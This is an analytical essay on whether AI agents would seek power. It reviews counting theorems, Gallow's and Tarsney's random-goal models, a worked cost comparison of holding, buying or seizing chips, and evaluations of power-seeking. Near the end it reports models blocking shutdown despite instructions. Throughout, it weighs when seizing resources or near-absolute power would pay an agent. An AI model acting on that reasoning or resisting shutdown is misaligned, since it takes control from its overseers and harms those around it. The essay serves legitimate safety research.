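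Thorstad's third objection is that we can't learn much about an actual agent from relabelled versions of its goal. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, both states of the left room at 2 and both states of the right room at 1. It will shut down, even though most relabellings of its goal would make it do something else. The number of such relabellings matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them as its goal. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, and he denies that he has avoided those values by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates far more harmful relabellings but doesn't make him any more likely to be harmful.

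Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is a partial answer, because it uses relabellings that training could not have ruled out. If training teaches an agent nothing about some situation, its values there may be close to random. Thorstad would answer that modern systems learn from vast amounts of text about nearly everything, so few situations are that new to them. To illustrate this, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving moral reasons. The refusal shows that the model can give the right answer, but it is weaker evidence of how a system would act during a long task.

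*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also argues that training would fail to remove dangerous goals even with plenty of data. In its account, a system that wanted power and expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour would behave well during training, and its high rewards would then reinforce its desire for power. If so, it would be wrong to attribute such goals to luck. But this argument assumes that the system already has a harmful goal and understands its situation, and the counting theorems don't establish either assumption.

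### What Turner now says

Turner has largely given up on applying the theorems. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his introduction to the first paper, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". In 2024 he wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking, and called both of his papers irrelevant counting arguments.

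The first of his two reasons concerns reward. The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, but in modern training the reward mainly controls how strongly each update reinforces what the system has just done. A system trained this way may end up pursuing something else, or nothing in particular. The paper with Tadepalli already mentioned this in a footnote, and in 2023 he still thought the paper treated reward more realistically.

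The second reason is that counting is a poor way to predict what neural networks learn. Turner quotes an argument that Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made against a related claim, that training will probably produce systems that only pretend to share our goals. Networks trained on some four-digit addition problems do learn to add, even though almost all the functions that get those problems right fail on the problems left out of training. Training must strongly favor some functions over others, so the fact that most functions have a property is very weak evidence that the trained network will have it.

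This is a strong objection to giving every relabelling the same weight, and Thorstad makes a similar one based on moral learning. The objection doesn't show that trained systems are safe, since training might favor goals that lead to power-seeking, and Turner writes that he is not arguing that alignment is easy. When a commenter asked about training a system for a very long time, in rich environments, to pursue outcomes in general, Turner agreed that it could be a very bad idea. He worries that people would be training for agency and might get it, and this worry doesn't depend on a counting argument.

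### How power differs from a real option

The formulas for power and for the value of a real option look alike because each is the average of a maximum. The widget firm's right to build is worth the best the firm can do at each price, averaged over prices. The power of the right-hand room is the value of the better of its two states, averaged over goals.

| | Real option | Power |
|---|---|---|
| The average is over | states of the world | goals |
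| The maximum is over | what the firm can do in that state | what the agent can do for that goal |
| The uncertain party is | the holder | whoever is predicting the agent |

The difference in the last row matters most. The widget firm doesn't know next year's price, so both choices are useful to it, and it would lose 773 without the right to build. An agent in the two-room example knows its goal and everything about its world. If it wants the bottom right state, bricking up the top right one leaves the agent no worse off, even though the power of the room falls from 0.67 to 0.50.

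The right to decide later fails the tests for option value here, because although shutdown is irreversible, the agent will learn nothing that could change its choice. It goes right because its favourite state happens to be there. The theorems therefore give someone who doesn't know the agent's goal a reason to guess that it will choose the side with more outcomes, provided its possible goals are spread roughly evenly over those outcomes. They don't show that the agent would give anything up to keep its options open.

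The two ideas coincide when the option holder is the one who doesn't know the goal. Kreps's diner doesn't know whether they will want salad or steak, so the larger menu is valuable to them. An agent that expects its own goals to change is in the same position only if it cares about satisfying the later goals, and it might instead prefer to prevent the change.

An agent with a fixed goal can also have real options, because it may not know which means will work. It would then hold general resources for the same reason a company does when it doesn't yet know which machine to buy.

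## Whether an agent with unknown goals would gather resources

An agent that gathered resources before it knew what it needed would have to give something up for that flexibility, and the counting theorems mostly leave this out. Like Thorstad, Gallow (2024) distinguishes in *Instrumental Divergence* between what would be useful to an agent and what it would pursue, which also depends on what the agent would have to give up and the chance of failure.

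In "Instrumental Divergence", J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent with random desires would choose. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, better thinking, better technology or more resources, the other items on Nick Bostrom's list of means that serve most goals.

### Drawing desires at random

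In Gallow's model, a world is a complete account of how everything might turn out. The agent's desires give each world a number, higher for worlds it likes better. To represent our ignorance of these desires, he draws the numbers at random under three conditions. The expected number is the same for every world. Each number is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it. And knowing how much the agent likes some worlds doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others. For some results he also assumes that the numbers follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, $\sigma$, for every world.

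The agent chooses the act $A$ with the highest expected value, which is $\sum_W P_A(W)\,D(W)$, where $P_A(W)$ is the chance that $A$ leads to world $W$ and $D(W)$ is the number for that world. If an act is certain to lead to one world, its value is a single random draw. If it could lead to several, its value is an average of several draws, and averages tend to be less extreme. Seen from outside, the standard deviation of the act's value is

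$$\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

Suppose the agent has three acts, and $\sigma$ is 1.

| Act | Standard deviation of its value | Chance that it is the best |
|---|---|---|
| One certain result | 1.00 | 38% |
| Two equally likely results | 0.71 | 33% |
| Four equally likely results | 0.50 | 29% |

These percentages match those in Gallow's illustration. The act with a certain result is both the most likely to be the best and the most likely to be the worst, because its value varies most.

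In Gallow's model, an agent choosing between two acts is equally likely to prefer either, however much one of them leaves to chance. If the choice is simply whether to take over a power station, the odds are even. With more acts, the chance of choosing any one of them is at least $1/2^{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of acts, so it is at least 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four. It also can't exceed 50%, because an act must beat every other act to be chosen, and it has only a 50% chance of beating any particular one.

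These limits depend on what Gallow calls a grand world, in which the agent may care about which act it performs as well as the act's consequences. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might dislike stopping to take over a power station, even if the station would speed up the work later. Turner and colleagues' theorems exclude such preferences because their agent cares only about the states it visits.

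### When one choice leads to another

The other two biases appear when the agent makes several decisions in a row. Suppose it sees one prize a day for five days and can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent waits on the first day four times out of five, whether it plans everything at the start or decides afresh each day.

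The bias towards keeping its desires has the same source. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that it will always take the first prize. It might care about whether its desires changed as well as which prize it gets, so there are three possible results. Two of them follow from keeping its desires, so if each result is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a two in three chance that it keeps them. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rationality doesn't generally require an agent to keep its desires, because it can be good at choosing means to its ends without preserving those ends.

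A choice that might lead to more choices can also be dangerous. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With ten rounds, there are eleven plans: take the safe option in one of the ten rounds, or never take it. Ten of these plans begin with Russian roulette, so if all eleven are equally likely, the agent has a ten-in-eleven chance of playing in the first round, even though it may die before it can make the later choices.

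Gathering resources can therefore be attractive because it opens up more plans, but the lower predictability of those plans can make it less attractive. Suppose an agent can carry out one of three plans now, each with a guaranteed result. If it gathers resources first, it can instead choose from some number of more ambitious plans. If the agent's desires are drawn from a bell curve, these are the chances that it gathers resources.

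| Ambitious plans available | Each has one certain result | Each has four equally likely results |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 31% |
| 10 | 77% | 47% |
| 30 | 91% | 60% |

In the last column, resources have to open up more than ten plans to make up for the uncertainty about three. An agent may face a lot of this uncertainty if it expects rivals to react to its growing stock of resources.

Gallow applies the same reasoning to the fear that such an agent would eliminate people. A world without people might be more predictable, but trying to eliminate them might not be, since nobody can be sure how they would respond. A world without people might also offer fewer choices, which is the point Thorstad cites him for. Gallow concludes that the three biases give only weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

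### One plan against another, or one first step against another

A commenter on Gallow's online draft objected that he was comparing the wrong things. Suppose an agent on a straight road has five days. Each day it can walk a kilometre either way or stay where it is. Alternatively, it can spend the first day building a bicycle, and on each remaining day ride three kilometres either way or stay. Gallow's result implies that any particular sequence of walks is as likely to beat a particular sequence of rides as to lose to it. But to predict whether the agent will build the bicycle, we need to compare the best of the 243 possible walks with the best of the 81 possible rides.

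Gallow replied that two biases compete here. An early action that leaves more choices open begins more plans, which makes the agent more likely to take it, but those plans are less predictable, which makes the agent less likely to take it. He said he had no idea which bias would win in the commenter's example. The table above shows that either bias can win.

In the bicycle example, though, neither bias favours building, because the result of every plan is certain and riding offers the same three choices a day as walking. If the agent has a separate random liking for each complete five-day history, it builds the bicycle a quarter of the time, as often as it makes each of the other three first moves. Whether it has any special reason to build depends on how its goal treats places that are close together.

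| What the agent wants | Walking is best | Building is best | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| To end at its favourite of the 17 places it could reach, each with its own random value | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| To end as near as possible to one of the 25 places within 12 km | 8 | 14 | 3 |

Each figure is a number of possible favourite places. The bicycle does worse in the first row because it can reach only 9 places, against 11 on foot. It does better in the second because 8 places are out of reach either way, and the bicycle can get closer to all of them.

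The second kind of goal breaks Gallow's third condition, since knowing how much the agent likes one place tells us how much it likes the next. Many real goals are like this. For example, someone who wants a room at 20 degrees is nearly as happy at 21. The objection is therefore strong, and it explains why tools and resources look so useful in ordinary life. But, like the reply to Thorstad's Dreamland, it has to assume something about the agent's goals. Gallow also said that the natural place to object to his model was its way of spreading probabilities over desires. Thorstad draws the related lesson that arguments for power-seeking may need technical assumptions about how a system works as well as assumptions about its goals.

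### Ranking positions by power

Christian Tarsney accepts some of Gallow's doubts but thinks there is some truth in the idea of convergent power-seeking. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he represents the agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it at others, and every path ends in one of a limited number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent would do at each point where it has a choice, so it gives every outcome a probability. A position in the tree is more powerful if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of these probabilities. Turner and colleagues instead defined power as an average over goals.

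Tarsney's random agent assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much it values that outcome. He assumes that swapping the outcomes' names doesn't change the probabilities of these values, that no set of values is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is never indifferent between all the outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the values are independent, but his first assumption still excludes goals like the cyclist's, which treat neighbouring places alike. He then gives four ways for position A to have more power than position B.

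| A has more power than B if | Which would a random agent choose? |
|---|---|
| A allows everything B does, and more | More likely A |
| A allows everything B does, and can improve on it in every direction | Almost certainly A |
| A allows everything B does, and more, once some outcomes swap names | At least as likely A |
| A can improve on B in every direction, once some outcomes swap names | More likely A |

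For example, suppose B offers tea, A offers tea or coffee, and the agent is equally likely to prefer either drink. An agent that prefers coffee chooses A, and one that prefers tea picks between A and B at random, so the chance of choosing A is 75%. For an improvement in every direction, suppose instead that B gives each of three outcomes a one-third chance, and A lets the agent move ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will then choose A.

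Survival fits the first definition if an agent that stays alive can do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died. So does free information, because the agent can ignore it. Money or computing power might fit the second if it raises the agent's chance of success at anything it tries. But Tarsney admits that these are idealisations. Most real choices close off some possibilities as they open others, so one option rarely includes every possibility that another offers.

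He also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent is likely to choose. A tree with three outcomes shows why. If the agent goes left, it can rule out one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. If it goes right, it can raise one outcome's chance to 60%, leaving the other two at 20% each.

| How the agent values the three outcomes | Left | Right |
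|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is happy with two of the outcomes goes left to avoid the third, while an agent that wants only one goes right to make it more likely. If the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one $m$, left is worth $(1+m)/2$ and right is worth $(3+m)/5$, so the agent goes left if $m$ is above one third. Knowing that the agent's goals are random doesn't settle whether it is more likely to go left or right.

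If each value is a random number between 0 and 1, two-thirds of agents go left. If the values follow the exponential distribution, so that most are small and a few are large, exactly half do. If nearly all agents want a single outcome, nearly all go right.

Measuring how much the agent can achieve doesn't reliably predict its preference either. Tarsney considers a score that averages, over all sets of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give each set. Left scores 0.69 and right scores 0.65, but an agent with only one good outcome still prefers right.

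He thinks an agent's behavior is easier to predict if it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would serve every goal almost equally well, so the prediction wouldn't depend on knowing the agent's goal. Even then, whether the agent should seek that power depends on its alternatives. Suppose its best possible future is worth 1, its worst is worth 0, and its present prospects are worth 0.5. If a failed bid for absolute power leaves it with 0, it should try only if its chance of success is above 50%. If its prospects are already worth 0.9, it needs a chance above 90%. In a world with many strong rivals, success might only raise its prospects from 0.5 to 0.55, so it would need a chance above about 91%.

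An agent can gain power without others losing it. If a group of friends ordering pizza would all give way to anyone who expressed a wish, each of them has absolute power over the order. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't give way. His theorems don't show when an agent would gain by disempowering others, and he leaves open whether real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

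### When to hold, trade or seize

Gathering a resource can be better for an agent than doing nothing but worse than getting the resource another way. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that whether an action promotes a goal always depends on what the agent would do instead. Gathering more energy than it needs seems useful to an agent because it can trade the surplus for something else, but an agent that can trade can also buy energy when it needs some. Sharadin concludes that instrumental convergence gives us no reason to be scared. That conclusion is too strong, since gathering might turn out to be better than buying, but he is right to compare gathering with the alternatives.

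Suppose an agent may need a batch of computer chips next year. The chips cost 100 today and will cost 130 next year. If the agent buys them today and doesn't need them, it can resell them for 80. It could also wait until it needs them and then try to seize somebody else's. An attempt costs 30 and works 80% of the time. These are the expected costs, leaving out interest.

| Chance of needing the chips | Hold | Buy when needed | Seize, if failure costs 200 | Seize, if failure costs 1,000 |
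|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 13 | 7 | 23 |
| 40% | 52 | 52 | 28 | 92 |
| 80% | 84 | 104 | 56 | 184 |

Holding the chips is cheaper than buying them later at 130 if the agent is more than 40% likely to need them. If it would need them only in a general shortage, when they would cost 250, the threshold falls to about 12%. But a stock attracts thieves, and with a one-in-four chance of losing the chips before next year, holding is never cheaper than buying later at 130.

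Seizing the chips is cheaper on average than buying them if failure costs less than 500, counting both the punishment and the price of the chips the agent still needs. This limit rises to 2,000 if the agent has a 95% chance of success, and to 10,000 if it has a 99% chance. People often reply to Gallow that a far more intelligent agent could acquire resources at little cost. He answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so this assumes something about its desires. He is right about costs such as time away from its work, but the chance of failure doesn't depend on what the agent wants. A more capable agent could be more likely to succeed whatever its goal is.

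Rivals can make seizing resources a worse choice than buying them, even when the seizure succeeds. In the case where failure costs 200, seizing costs 70 on average and buying costs 130. If others then refuse to trade with the agent and it loses more than 60 as a result, it should have bought the chips. They may also start guarding what they own, which lowers its chance of success next time. These responses work only if others can still punish the agent or refuse to trade with it. They would do little to deter an agent that could gain near-absolute power in a single attempt, so Tarsney's condition matters here too.

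How much an agent gathers also depends on whether its goal can be finished. Gallow imagines an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Collecting resources would delay the milk. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible will always have a use for more chips, so it should buy them at 100 instead of waiting to pay 130. It still has to divide its time between getting chips and calculating.

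### What tests of AI systems measure

There is little evidence on whether trained AI systems gather more resources than their tasks require. Researchers have built tests for related behaviour, but it is hard to tell from a system's actions whether acquiring a resource was a goal, a step it judged necessary for the task, or a careless mistake.

*SysAdmin* (2026) describes a test of power-seeking in leading AI models. Five language models judge the records of what the tested model did, each checking for one kind of behaviour: self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to the environment or strategic concealment. They look for actions that the task did not strictly require. Installing monitoring software, for example, may be power-seeking only if nobody told the model to do it.

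The judges in *SysAdmin* flag such actions even when the model's written reasoning reveals no intention. But it is often unclear what a task requires, and *SysAdmin* reports that the judges tended to flag too much. This can distort the results badly if real power-seeking is rare. Suppose a model seeks power in 2% of runs, and a judge catches all of these but also flags 10% of the harmless runs. The judge will flag about 12% of runs, and only about one flag in six will be correct. Calibrating the judges against human annotations, as the paper does, should reduce the problem, although people also disagree about what a task requires.

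*PropensityBench* (2025) tests how AI agents behave under different levels of pressure. The deadline ranges from more than six months away to less than an hour, the possible loss from under 5% of operations to over 95%, and the agent's remaining processing power from nearly all of it to less than 1%. Another scale varies the authority on offer, from control of less than 5% of an organisation to 99.9%.

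This last scale comes closest to Tarsney's question, because it goes from a little power to nearly absolute power. If an agent broke more rules as the offered authority increased, while the rest of the scenario stayed the same, that would suggest it responds to power. But it could also be following what it takes to be the story's script, since the authority in a test scenario usually exists only in the text. Rule-breaking under a deadline or a shortage is weaker evidence of power-seeking, because an agent that only wants to finish its task might also take more than it should when short of time or processing power.

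A third approach measures what an agent could do without specifying a goal for it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions determine which future states it reaches. Its method, EELMA, uses the text of an agent's interactions, so it can cover tasks such as browsing and coding, where nobody can list all the possible states.

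Empowerment combines the two things that Gallow found could conflict. Eight buttons that each reliably lead to a different state give an agent three bits of control, since it takes three yes-or-no choices to pick one of eight. If each button works only half the time and otherwise leads to one of the eight states at random, the agent has about 0.8 bits, less than it would have with two reliable buttons. But empowerment measures only what an agent is able to do, and an agent with a great deal of control could be inclined to use it only for the task it was given.

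The wording of a task can affect whether an AI model resists being shut down. In May 2025 the research group Palisade gave AI models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Three OpenAI models blocked the shutdown in 12, 7 and 1 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that models complied once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. So the models may have been trying to finish the task as they understood it, without valuing their survival for any other reason.

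A better test of whether an AI system values options would penalize it for requesting extra resources. Suppose an agent's task needs ten gigabytes of memory, and asking for more lowers its score slightly. In some runs the task might grow later, and in others the agent knows it won't. An agent that weighs option value would ask for extra memory only if the task might grow. One that wants memory for its own sake would ask in both cases, even as the penalty grew. A careless agent might also ask in both cases, but it should stop once somebody points out the penalty.
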